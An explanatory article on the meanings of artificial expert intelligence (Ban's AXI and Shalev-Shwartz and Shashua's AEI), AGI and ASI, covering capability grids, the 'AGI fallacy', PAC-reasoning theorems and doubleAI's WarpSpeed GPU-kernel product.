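# Artificial expert intelligence (AXI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI): what the terms mean and how they differ from general AI

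## Breadth and performance, the two measures behind the terms

Artificial expert intelligence (AXI) is AI that works at the level of a human expert, or with an expert's flexibility, inside a limited field. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both terms get their meaning by contrast with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs about as well as a human across most cognitive tasks. Writers disagree about which human and which tasks to use in that comparison.

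Most introductions to the subject arrange the ideas in three steps, from narrow AI to AGI to ASI. Narrow AI operates only in a limited domain. The *Narrow AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of advanced AI, gives chess and driving as examples. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) calls the steps "levels of capability". It defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single function "at human level or better", AGI as one that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can, and ASI as one that surpasses humans in virtually all domains.

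These definitions combine two measures, the range of tasks and the quality of the work. From narrow AI to AGI, the range grows, but the quality may well fall. The best chess programs play far better than any human, while an AGI only has to do most things about as well as a person. From AGI to ASI, the range stays roughly the same and the quality rises. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three categories and explicitly sorts AI "on the basis of task scope and performance". Two criteria give at least four combinations, but the scheme has only three names.

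This problem appears when people try to label real systems. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts still consider ChatGPT narrow AI, though some think current models have moved beyond that. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts the 2023 version of ChatGPT in the lowest grade of AGI. A reader could accept both papers' accounts of what ChatGPT can do and still not know which label to use.

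### Breadth and level

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, and performance is how well it does them. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their classification on these two measures, calling breadth "generality". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, refer to the same two measures when they require the "versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult.

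Breadth needs to be measured together with performance, because even a program that answers every question at random has breadth. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial, but replied that if a model's code or mathematics is unreliable, the model is not yet general in a useful sense.

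Breadth also depends on performance, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a system does 90 of them at least as well as an untrained person, 40 at least as well as a trained one, and 3 better than anyone alive. Its breadth is 90, 40 or 3 tasks, depending on the target level, and raising that level can never increase it. People who call a system "general" are therefore assuming a target level, though they usually don't state it.

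Breadth also comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues have only two columns for it, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, reports that they objected to treating generality as an either-or property and based their levels on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a "Broad" column between narrow and general for systems that handle diverse, complex tasks in several domains. Nobody has settled how many tasks a system must handle to count as general. Morris and colleagues expect a very high percentage but probably not all of them, since individual people's abilities are also uneven and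 people still count as generally intelligent.

### Four systems on a grid

Four example systems illustrate the gap in the three-step scheme. The first is a chess engine that beats every human player. The second is an office assistant that drafts letters, books travel, fills in spreadsheets and summarises reports about as well as a competent employee, and copes with most other desk work. The third matches the best living chemist at chemistry, including planning a synthesis, interpreting measurements and designing the next experiment, but is useless at anything else. The fourth is better than every person at everything.

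| | Below the best human | At or above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| **One task or one field** | (a spelling checker) | Chess engine; chemistry system |
| **Most cognitive tasks** | Office assistant | System better than everyone at everything |

On this grid, "narrow AI" covers the whole top row, AGI is the bottom left cell and ASI is the bottom right. The three-step scheme first increases breadth, from narrow AI to AGI, and then performance, from AGI to ASI. It separates broad systems by performance level but groups all narrow systems together.

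The chemist is hard to classify. It is too broad for narrow AI as O'Neill and colleagues define it, because chemistry is not a single function, and it is far too limited for AGI, let alone ASI. LessWrong's looser wording, "a relatively limited domain", might include it, but that would give it the same label as the spelling checker and hide what is interesting about it. Another option is to broaden the meaning of AGI. In Emory University's *When talking about artificial general intelligence, definitions matter* (2025), Joe Sutherland, who directs the university's Center for AI Learning, observes that some major laboratories now use AGI for programs that match or beat expert humans at specific tasks. By that usage the chemist counts as AGI, but oddly the chess engine does too.

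The grid is not perfect either. The chemist shares a cell with the chess engine although it does many more kinds of work. An extra "Broad" column would not obviously help, since that column is for systems that span several domains and the chemist has one. (One could count the branches of chemistry as separate domains, but then almost any field would qualify.)

### Compared with whom

The grid uses the best human as the dividing line between its columns. Comparing systems with a different group of people can move them across the line without any change in the systems themselves. Morris and colleagues noticed this problem in older definitions of AGI, which left open both "what tasks?" and "which people?".

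Current definitions differ widely on whom a system should be compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median human for AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues use one well-educated adult and explicitly rule out the pooled knowledge and skills of all such adults. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, lists further definitions, with comparisons ranging from the typical human to the best professionals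 in each field.

"Expert-level" therefore means little without a stated point of comparison. Far fewer than one adult in a hundred practises chemistry, so a system could know more chemistry than 99 adults out of 100 and still be no use in a laboratory. Even the 50th percentile of working chemists is a harder target than the 99th percentile of the general public. Matching the best living chemist is harder again, and that standard depends on one person's abilities. The hardest comparison is with a whole field. For ASI, Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem.

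Where the four systems fall in the grid depends on which humans they are compared with. Against the median adult, all four probably belong in the right-hand column, including the office assistant, at least for office work. Against a whole field, the chemist moves to the left-hand column, because matching the best individual chemist falls far short of outperforming chemistry as a profession. The chess engine stays on the right, since it would also beat a roomful of grandmasters working without a computer. Morris and colleagues would call the system that beats everyone at everything ASI, because their top level means outperforming every human. Genewein and colleagues might not, because a system can beat each person individually and still lose to ten thousand people working together. They place systems that are at expert level, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks somewhere between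 their AGI and their ASI, and grant that such a system would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

### Autonomy

Some definitions add a fourth property, autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Adewumi and colleagues include autonomous self-improvement in their definition of ASI, and O'Neill and colleagues add that an ASI may be able to set its own goals. Adewumi and colleagues also distinguish three levels of autonomy: achieving objectives that someone else has set, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing objectives of one's own.

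Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI at all to AI as a fully autonomous agent, because a developer could build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone, or allow it more freedom in some settings than in others. The separation seems right for specialist systems too. A chemistry system that answers questions and one that runs a laboratory overnight may have the same breadth and performance level but carry different risks. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a general system that excels in many cognitive domains might qualify as AGI under an economic definition and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers.

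### The specialist's place

Breadth, level and yardstick are enough to describe the chemist, but they do not settle whether an expert specialist is a category of its own, a step towards ASI, or just one part of a general system's uneven abilities. This question recurs in the debates over expert AI and superintelligence.

The case for a separate category is strongest if specialising is a good way to build AI in the long run. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that humans are truly general, and argue that AI should specialise and aim for superhuman performance where it does. But they propose an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Such a system could learn chemistry one year and law the next, so their argument only partly supports a category of systems that stay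 in one field.

If specialists are a step towards ASI, the obvious route is to add expertise one field at a time. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* describes three stages that depend partly on the number of skills at expert level and partly on performance in general tasks. This route works only if mastering one field makes the next one easier. Otherwise, each field remains a separate project. A system that could automate nearly all AI research would speed up work on every other capability, which is why Sarma and colleagues list this as a separate milestone.

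The remaining possibility is that the chemist is the strongest part of a broader system rather than a separate system. Researchers call such a system "jagged" because it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, on ten equally weighted abilities. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, zero for storing new long-term memories, and 57% overall. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because AI models are already far ahead of humans in some respects.

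Whether a system with uneven abilities counts as human-level depends on how one combines its scores. According to a text on the EA Forum, a discussion site, strengths may offset weaknesses in a weaker sense of "human-level", but it is unclear how to trade one ability against another. Hendrycks and colleagues average scores in this way, and they warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would be badly impaired. Burnell and colleagues look at the lowest scores instead, and treat a score below the human median on even one of their ten faculties as a significant weakness. A system that is expert only in chemistry does badly by either method.

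Its natural label would be artificial expert intelligence, but the phrase has two definitions, with different abbreviations. AXI comes from a LessWrong post, *The case for artificial expert intelligence (AXI)*, which defines it by breadth, as a system that is "generalized across a cluster of tasks and capabilities but isn't general AI". AEI comes from *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, 2024), which defines it mainly by level of performance, as a system that combines knowledge of a domain with the precise, critical reasoning of top human experts. The paper opens with a question from the Talmud, whether to prefer a scholar with broad knowledge or one with exceptional sharpness in a single subject. The chemistry system would satisfy both definitions. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is one of the LessWrong post's main examples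 of AXI, but it would fall far short of AEI because it could produce stories, poems and scripts, though none of them expertly.

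## AXI as a stage between narrow and general AI

Yuli Ban, a regular writer on futurist forums, proposed AXI in a LessWrong post that probably dates from between November 2019 and May 2020. Ban discussed MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind first described in November 2019, and treated GPT-2 as OpenAI's latest language model. OpenAI announced the far larger GPT-3 in May 2020, as Gwern recounts in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Ban claimed no authority on the subject, and warned that everything in the post might be fundamentally wrong and that the term would probably never take off.

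Ban objected that the usual scheme jumps from AI that does one thing to AI that does everything. Under that scheme, a program that seems to do several things is a bundle of narrow programs. Ban wanted a name for a single system that can do a cluster of related tasks.

### From "less-narrow AI" to AXI

The idea of a stage between narrow and general AI is older than the term AXI. In *Types of Artificial Intelligence*, Ban (2017) argued that "less-narrow AI" must exist and split the usual three stages into five. Weak narrow AI, such as a pocket calculator, does only what a programmer specified. Strong narrow AI, such as Apple's assistant Siri, can learn within its field. Weak general AI learns many things and applies what it has learned to new tasks, though it may be no more intelligent overall than a mouse. Strong general AI matches a healthy human, and super AI is the final stage.

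Ban proposed a test with cakes to separate the second step from the third. Suppose an assistant works out its own recipe for a cake, and someone then asks it for brownies. The assistant is strong narrow AI if it has to learn baking from scratch, and weak general AI if it reuses what it knows about cakes. The test checks for transfer between related tasks, so a long list of skills is not enough to pass.

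By the time of the LessWrong post, Ban had settled on "artificial expert intelligence", partly because the abbreviation AXI was not taken and sounded "cyberpunk". "Artificial specialized intelligence" would have shortened to ASI, which already stood for artificial superintelligence, and "artificial networked intelligence" to ANI, a common abbreviation for narrow AI. Ban's more serious reason was that an expert knows a small group of areas and can explain how they relate, unlike a polymath who knows everything or a student who has memorised a few equations. Ban admitted that the term could be confused with expert systems, an older kind of program that applies rules written by human specialists.

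In the first post, Ban could not remember where the phrase had first come up. In a follow-up on LessWrong in January 2026, Ban wrote that somebody had suggested it in about 2018, but did not name the person.

In the first post, Ban rejected the more obvious label, "proto-AGI", because it implied that a developer could reach AGI just by adding computing power and tasks. Ban thought the obstacle was the architecture, the system's basic design, and placed AXI closer to narrow AI than to AGI.

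### MuZero and GPT-2

Ban's two main examples are broad in different ways. One of them, MuZero, combines a search through possible moves with a learned model of the game. Its developers reported that it achieved superhuman play in a range of games without being given the rules, according to the abstract quoted by LessWrong commenter danield. Ban described it as one network that had mastered more than fifty games, but added that it probably needed retraining for each.

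That qualification weakens the example. DeepMind used one general learning method for all the games, but it trained a separate network for each, and the network that learned chess could not play Go. By the cake test, a program that has to learn each new game from scratch is still strong narrow AI.

GPT-2 is the better example because a single trained network handles all its tasks. It continues a piece of text, so it can attempt any task that can be written as text to continue, even composing a tune in written notation or playing chess by listing moves. In 2020 most such models still needed extra training to do any one task well, as Ban acknowledged, but they didn't need a new design.

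Ban then argued that all digital data can be treated as a kind of language, so a text generator could in theory do anything a computer can do. This goes too far, because GPT-2's "cluster of related tasks" would then include every task on a computer, removing the limit that was supposed to separate AXI from AGI. Almost any two tasks are related under some description, so the definition needs a way to measure how closely they are related, which Ban doesn't offer.

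### The AGI fallacy

Ban wanted the new category mainly because of its effect on predictions. The post describes a mistake that it calls the AGI fallacy, which goes like this:

1. Some task X is far beyond any current narrow system, so people assume that it needs AGI.
2. They believe that AGI is Z years away. Ban used 50 years as an illustration.
3. They conclude that X is also about Z years away, and that anyone who achieves X must be close to AGI.

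The reasoning is sound if X really does need AGI, so the error is usually in the first step. An AGI would be *sufficient* for X, more or less by definition, and people slip from there into thinking it is *necessary*. Suppose that several methods would each be enough to do X. Then X arrives with the earliest of them:

T(X) = min(T(AGI), T(method 1), T(method 2), …)

Here T is the number of years until something becomes possible. Using T(AGI) as the estimate for X ignores the other ways to achieve X, so for any given forecast of AGI, the estimate can be too late but never too early. If AGI is 50 years away and a combination of narrow tools that can achieve X is five years away, X is five years away.

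Ban linked this to the better-known "AI effect", in which people stop calling something AI once a computer can do it. The AGI fallacy distorts people's expectations of future AI rather than their view of past achievements. In both cases, people assume that an impressive task must need real, general intelligence.

The post's example is a five-minute, photorealistic video of a person talking. The system has to invent the person, make them move naturally, write what they say, produce the voice and keep all of it consistent throughout. In 2020, this could easily have seemed to require AGI. Ban wrote that someone who feared fake videos but expected AGI in 50 years would have thought of the threat as being as distant as their own death from old age, while someone who expected such videos within five years would have started preparing.

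The five-year estimate was about right. By 2023 companies such as Synthesia and HeyGen were selling videos of lifelike presenters who could speak a script for several minutes, and a language model could write the script. Those presenters were mostly digital copies of filmed actors rather than invented people. Models that generate the person, the movement and the voice together came later and began with short clips. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, made clips of about eight seconds. On a strict reading of the example, the date is therefore 2025 or later, still decades earlier than the fallacy would have suggested.

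This is good evidence against the fallacy, but weaker evidence for AXI. The presenter services joined a text generator, a voice generator and a face animator, the kind of bundle of narrow systems that Ban wanted to distinguish from AXI. To avoid the fallacy, a forecaster only has to notice that some route to X doesn't require AGI, whether that route uses one broad system or five narrow ones.

Such predictions are also hard to check afterwards. Anyone who thinks the language models of 2023 were already AGI, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did, can say that the video did need AGI and that AGI came early. The prediction is testable only if the forecaster says beforehand what would count as AGI.

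### General capability and general function

The follow-up appeared on 5 January 2026, according to LessWrong's index of posts on narrow AI. In it, Ban gave the abbreviation a second meaning, "expanded narrow" intelligence, and changed the test for the category. The test in the first post was how many related tasks a system can do. The follow-up distinguishes general *capability*, the range of things a system can do, from general *function*, roughly the ability to cope with whatever comes up. A system with general function can correct its own errors, anticipate what will happen next and work in situations unlike those in its training.

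In Ban's scheme, ordinary narrow AI neither has general capability nor functions generally, AXI has general capability but still functions narrowly, and the first AGIs will have both properties. Ban now accepts the name "proto-AGI" for these first AGIs, having rejected it for AXI in the first post. Ban classes ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek as AXI and describes the present as "deep in the AXI phase".

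The follow-up's central example is Gato, a DeepMind model from May 2022 that Ban regards as the true start of the AI boom. According to DeepMind's description, reposted on TensorFlow's forum as *[Research] Gato*, the same network with the same weights plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, so Gato, unlike MuZero, did not need a separately trained network for each job. It covered 604 tasks and reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them.

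Some LessWrong readers called Gato a sub-human AGI within days. Ban disagreed in a 2022 Future Timeline forum thread titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, because Gato was too small and weak, and looked forward to a larger version. In 2026 Ban still disagreed, but now because Gato could not keep learning new kinds of input and output, did not tie its concepts to symbols, and seemed to have no coherent model of the world. Scaling up might answer the 2022 objection. The later objection is much closer to the first post's view that the obstacle is architectural, although Ban also leaves open that scaling may work.

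### The widget under the table

Ban illustrates general function with a robot arm that picks widgets off a conveyor belt. When a widget falls off and rolls under a table, a scripted machine reports an error or keeps grabbing at the air. A better one detects that something is wrong and calls a worker. A machine with general function works out where the widget must have gone, makes a new plan, retrieves it and carries on.

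Supermarket checkouts show the same division of labour. Scanners and conveyor belts do the predictable part of the job, and a clerk handles exceptions such as a crushed tomato, a missing barcode or an angry customer. In Ban's view, this is why automation has heavily changed the clerk's work without abolishing it.

Ban expects the change to general function to be abrupt, and compares it to liquid helium, which loses all its viscosity when it cools past a certain temperature. On this view, a system might automate 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks and still need a person to deal with surprises, then suddenly not need one. This is plausible as a claim about economics. If a night shift needs human help with one item in every thousand, the company still has to pay someone to be there, and it saves that wage only when the system no longer needs any help. The system's underlying ability could still improve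 gradually throughout.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, also from LessWrong, presents a starker view, in which a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. In both views, the last step is sudden. But in the binary view, systems short of AGI have no truly transformative capabilities, whereas Ban's reason for naming AXI was that such systems could cause great upheaval well before AGI arrives.

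### Do coding agents pass?

Ban cited coding systems as evidence that current models lack general function, reporting never having seen one that could work in any programming language and fix its code without a human pointing out the mistake. This claim was already out of date in January 2026, when coding agents could run a project's tests, read the error messages, change the code and rerun the tests without human help. As of late 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which they could hardly do if a person had to flag every bug.

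A defender of Ban could reply that software is an unusually orderly environment. A failed test shows that something is wrong, and often where, but there is no such signal when a widget rolls under a table. Agents are also less reliable with mistakes that no test exposes, such as misunderstanding what the customer wanted. So Ban's example fails as stated, but the broader claim about coping with surprises could still be true.

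But this reply creates a problem for Ban's categories. If an agent can recover from its own errors in software but not in a warehouse, then general function can also be limited to particular domains, and the categories have no place for a system that has it in only one. The imaginary chemistry system from the introduction is such a system. It uses the results of each experiment, including failures, to design the next, so its function is not narrow in Ban's sense, yet it can only do chemistry. The first post's definition fits this system well, but the follow-up's does not.

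Chatbots, by contrast, write poetry, explain tax law and debug programs, which are hard to describe as one cluster of related tasks. The original definition therefore excludes them unless "text" counts as a cluster. They count as AXI only because the follow-up changed the test from breadth to function.

Neither version requires a system to perform well, which is why GPT-2 could qualify. Gato was generally worse than models built for a single function, according to O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, while MuZero was superhuman. All three are AXI on Ban's account because "expert" refers to the range of an expert's knowledge, a few connected areas, and not to its quality. Most readers will assume it refers to quality, so calling a medical system an "artificial expert intelligence" could badly mislead them.

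The upper limit of AXI depends on how many tasks a general system must handle. That number is unsettled, and O'Reilly asked whether anyone could even list the tasks. Ban said in 2026 that even a proto-AGI should handle all the tasks in all jobs, which no human could do. This standard is much stricter than most definitions of AGI, and it makes the AXI stage very long, since a system that could do 95% of all jobs unaided would still be in it.

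### Who uses the term

Hardly anyone besides Ban seems to use "AXI" in this sense, and the term does not appear to have entered the forecasting literature. A copy of LessWrong's index stored in March 2026, two months after the follow-up post appeared, showed that post with 15 points and no comments, and did not list the first post. Even on Ban's home forum, a participant in the 2022 thread about Gato called the model "a less-narrow AI", Ban's phrase from 2017, instead of AXI.

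Other people have named the gap between narrow and general AI without reference to Ban. Downey (2023), in *Forget ANI, AGI, and ASI*, called it "artificial broad intelligence" and placed OpenAI's GPT models there, since they had a wide and growing range of skills but could not walk, smell or find the kitchen. The 2024 paper on specialised generalist AI has an extra "Broad" column for a similar category. "Broad" is arguably a better word than "expert", because it describes the range of tasks without suggesting a level of skill.

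Ban did correctly predict that people would keep calling intermediate models AGI. According to the follow-up, Ban wrote in a 2017 or 2018 post, which Ban could no longer find, that the 2020s would be full of such models. Two days after the follow-up appeared, Willison (2026) quoted the novelist Robin Sloan announcing that AGI had arrived. Sloan argues, much as Ban does, that earlier systems such as AlphaGo each served a particular purpose, and that language models did too, but that training them at such a scale produced something far more general. Sloan takes that generality to be what the G in AGI stands for, and so counts these models as AGI. Ban accepts that they have general capability but thinks AGI also requires general function.

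Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, took a middle position a month later with another abbreviation, AjoGI, for current systems that are expert across many cognitive tasks, though unevenly, and that get results in practice. The term keeps the word "general" and, unlike AXI, requires expert-level competence.

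## Artificial expert intelligence as a research programme and a product

Artificial expert intelligence has another sense, AEI, which describes how a system reasons, whereas Ban's AXI describes how many tasks a system can do. A company now uses AEI to sell its work. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, two Israeli computer scientists, introduced the term with seven colleagues in December 2024. Shashua had earlier co-founded Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The pair's new start-up, then called AAI and now doubleAI, hoped to build systems that perform "at the level of great scientists or mathematicians", according to CTech's *Amnon Shashua's new AI venture aims to push the limits*.

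The 2024 paper is purely theoretical. Products followed in 2026, beginning with WarpSpeed, which rewrites code for graphics processors. They are a limited test of the theory because they combine it with ordinary language models and a great deal of engineering.

### Skill and intelligence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that generality is "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for intelligence". It isn't necessary, they say, because humanity's greatest achievements often come from people with deep expertise in a focused field, and it isn't sufficient because a system can have a very wide range of skills and still lack intelligence by their definition.

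That definition comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 distinguished skill, which is what a system can do, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills given its existing knowledge. A child who becomes strong at chess had to learn the game, so the child's play is evidence of intelligence. A chess program may play far better without providing such evidence, because its moves may reflect the intelligence of the engineers who built it.

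Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that an intelligent system must learn while in use, not only during training. A language model that picks up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt meets this condition, though they consider the ability too limited for new, complex problems. In their view, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do not meet it. Those models use extra computing time on each question to search through possible chains of reasoning, but training has already fixed how they propose and evaluate each step. On this account, o1 has far more general skill than AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, but is no more intelligent.

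The argument that generality is unnecessary is weaker than it looks, because human experts are people with general abilities who have chosen to specialise. Marie Curie, for example, worked on a focused set of problems in radioactivity, but she also taught, raised money and ran a wartime X-ray service. The achievements of such experts suggest that a narrow focus is enough for great science, but they don't show that it could be done without general abilities.

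The verdict on o1 is also open to dispute. A reasoning model that tries a method, sees it fail and switches to another has arguably learned something about the problem, even though its weights stay the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count a model's use of examples in its prompt as learning, and that doesn't change the weights either.

### Logical, intuitive and scientific reasoning

The more practical part of the proposal concerns precision, the ability to separate correct statements from incorrect ones. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules determine which moves are legal. Ordinary reasoning has no such rules for identifying false claims, and one false claim can invalidate everything that follows from it.

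Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sort reasoners by how they handle this problem. A logical reasoner derives each claim strictly from earlier ones, so every step is certain. They think this works only in narrow domains such as theorem proving and games with clear rules. An intuitive reasoner has some chance of error at each step and no way to reduce it while working on a problem. A scientific reasoner, the kind they want to build, tests each step against observations and can make errors arbitrarily rare by running more tests.

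Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call scientific reasoning "System 3", extending the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's division of thought into a fast, instinctive System 1 and a reflective System 2. They acknowledge that System 3, unlike the other two, is an invention of recent centuries.

The argument against intuitive reasoning is arithmetical. Suppose that each step has a probability *e* of being wrong, that errors are independent and that a single error spoils the answer. A chain of *k* steps then succeeds with probability

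(1 − e)^k ≈ exp(−ke)

| Steps in the chain | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A reasoner that gets 99 out of 100 steps right fails on most problems that take 100 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows chains of reasoning ten times as long with the same rate of success. An intuitive reasoner can't reduce its errors that much, so it has to stay close to problems it has seen before, where short chains are enough.

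Real chains of reasoning can do better or worse than the formula predicts. A 100-step chain would succeed 99% of the time if all the errors fell on the same 1% of problems, and would never succeed if every step failed on a different 1%. The formula also leaves out the correction of mistakes. A mathematician who reaches an absurd result goes back and looks for the error, and a coding agent does something similar when it runs its tests. Neither is an intuitive reasoner in the strict sense, so the calculation applies to unchecked reasoning rather than to language models in general.

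### The parts of a PAC-reasoner

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of machine learning. A learned rule is approximately correct if it gives wrong answers on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs. "Probably" means that the chance of learning a worse rule is no more than another small number, δ. Both numbers are necessary because a random sample of examples might be misleading.

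In Valiant's theory, a learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to *d* to learn an unknown program of *d* characters. Finding a program that fits the examples is harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, and even at 100 characters there are too many to search. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose breaking the program into short pieces and checking each one separately.

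Their design has four components. Suppose, for example, that someone wants a program that takes a messy list of household incomes and returns the median. One plan is to convert every entry into a number, sort the numbers and pick the middle one.

The *actor* proposes the next step. It normally offers many alternatives, such as several ways to sort the list, and states which earlier results each one uses. It also supplies each proposal with an *example validator*, a small test that takes an input and an output and returns "true" or "false". For the sorting step, the validator could check that no number is smaller than the one before it and that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input.

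The *critic* runs every proposal on a sample of real inputs and keeps only the proposals that pass on all of them. If none pass, the search goes back and tries another branch. If the whole search fails, the system answers "I don't know".

The *decomposition oracle* judges whether the plan as a whole would complete the task if every step did its job. Suppose some households appear twice in the list and no step removes duplicates. The median would then be wrong even if the conversion, sorting and selection all worked perfectly, and the oracle has to detect this.

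The source of the validators and the oracle depends on the field. In science, experiments can serve as the validator. Many problems in computing have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For others, a developer can compare an efficient program's results with those of a slow one that tries every possibility, or test the efficient program on small cases and assume that it behaves the same way on large ones.

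### Theorem 1

The theorem gives the number of sample inputs, *m*, that the critic needs. Let |P| be the number of proposals at each step, and kmax the greatest number of steps allowed. The condition is

m ≥ ln(|P| · kmax / δ) · 2kmax / ε

If it holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the finished chain gives a correct output on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

With 1,000 proposals per step, at most 20 steps, an overall error rate of 10% and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, |P| · kmax / δ is 1,000 × 20 / 0.05 = 400,000. Its natural logarithm is about 12.9. The other factor is 2 × 20 / 0.1 = 400, and multiplying the two gives about 5,160 samples.

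The proof allots half of the permitted 10% error to the decomposition oracle, in case it approves a faulty plan. The remaining 5% covers the 20 steps, at 0.25% each. A proposal that fails on more than 0.25% of inputs has less than a 99.75% chance of passing one random test, and about one chance in 400,000 of passing all 5,160. With 1,000 proposals at each of 20 steps, there are at most 20,000 bad proposals. The chance that any of them passes every test is therefore at most 20,000 in 400,000, which is the 5% that the user chose.

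Under the formula, giving the actor a million times as many proposals at each step only doubles the number of samples required, to about 10,700, so the design works well even when most of the actor's proposals are bad. Doubling the number of steps also roughly doubles that number. Reducing the overall error rate from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten, to about 51,600.

Theorem 2 covers a top-down version. Programmers often write the main program first and have it call smaller functions that don't exist yet. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with merge sort, a standard sorting method in which the main routine relies on a helper that merges two sorted lists. The actor supplies a slow but simple substitute for each missing helper, so the critic can test the main routine immediately. The system then writes the real helper and tests it on the inputs the main routine passes to it. This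 version has no decomposition oracle, so the example above needs half as many samples, about 2,580.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem requires the samples to be independent and to come from the same source as the inputs the program will receive in use. If the income program passed its tests on tax records, the guarantee does not cover answers that people typed into an online survey.

It also defines a correct step as one that the example validator accepts. A validator that checks only whether a list is in order would accept a program that deletes half the entries, and more samples would not fix this. In the example, the decomposition oracle must be right about the plan on at least 95% of inputs, but the theorem does not show how to build such an oracle.

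The proof also assumes that the actor chose the proposals at each step before the sample was drawn. In a real search, the actor builds later steps on earlier ones that have already passed on those same inputs. A cautious user would draw new inputs for every step, about 103,000 for a chain of 20, and would also account for the branches that the search abandoned. This is practical for software, so the flaw is in the details of the proof more than in the idea.

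A computer can often run 5,160 tests of a short program in seconds, but that many tests would be impractical in other fields. For the imaginary chemistry system from the introduction, each test could be an experiment. At one experiment an hour, day and night, testing a single proposal for a single step would take 215 days. A real chemist needs far fewer experiments because they use theory and experience, which this theorem does not take into account.

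The guarantee also does not cover how often the system succeeds. It applies only when the search ends with a finished chain, so a system that always answered "I don't know" would never violate it. To be useful, the system needs an actor that proposes good steps.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that reliable tests and a sound plan are enough for reliable long reasoning, but they report no experiments. They concede that the method will be hard to extend to very diverse or poorly understood areas because it relies on validators and oracles made for each field. Their result is valuable where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as in much of programming, but it offers little to a historian explaining the causes of a war, because nobody knows how to write a validator for that.

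### WarpSpeed

doubleAI announced WarpSpeed in March 2026 as "the first Artificial Expert system" to surpass world-class engineers at making graphics-processor code fast. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computing for modern AI. The short programs that run on them, known as kernels, can differ greatly in speed depending on how they use memory and divide up the work, and few people are good at writing them.

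WarpSpeed rewrote every kernel in cuGraph, NVIDIA's library for analysing networks such as road maps or social connections. NVIDIA's engineers had refined the library for about a decade. The new versions ran 3.6 times as fast on average across three types of GPU. Every algorithm became faster, and 55% of the kernels more than doubled in speed. If 3.6 is an ordinary average over the kernels, that 55% must have become about five times as fast on average. doubleAI released the result as a drop-in replacement, so users do not have to change their own code.

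The company chose this field because AI lacks the advantages here that it has in mathematical olympiads and programming contests. There are only a few thousand well-optimised public examples to learn from. Correctness is hard to check because a problem may have several valid answers. A fast kernel also depends on a long series of decisions that affect one another. According to TechTime's *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA's GPU Code*, Shashua argued that "scaling alone cannot break this barrier" and that the task needed new algorithms.

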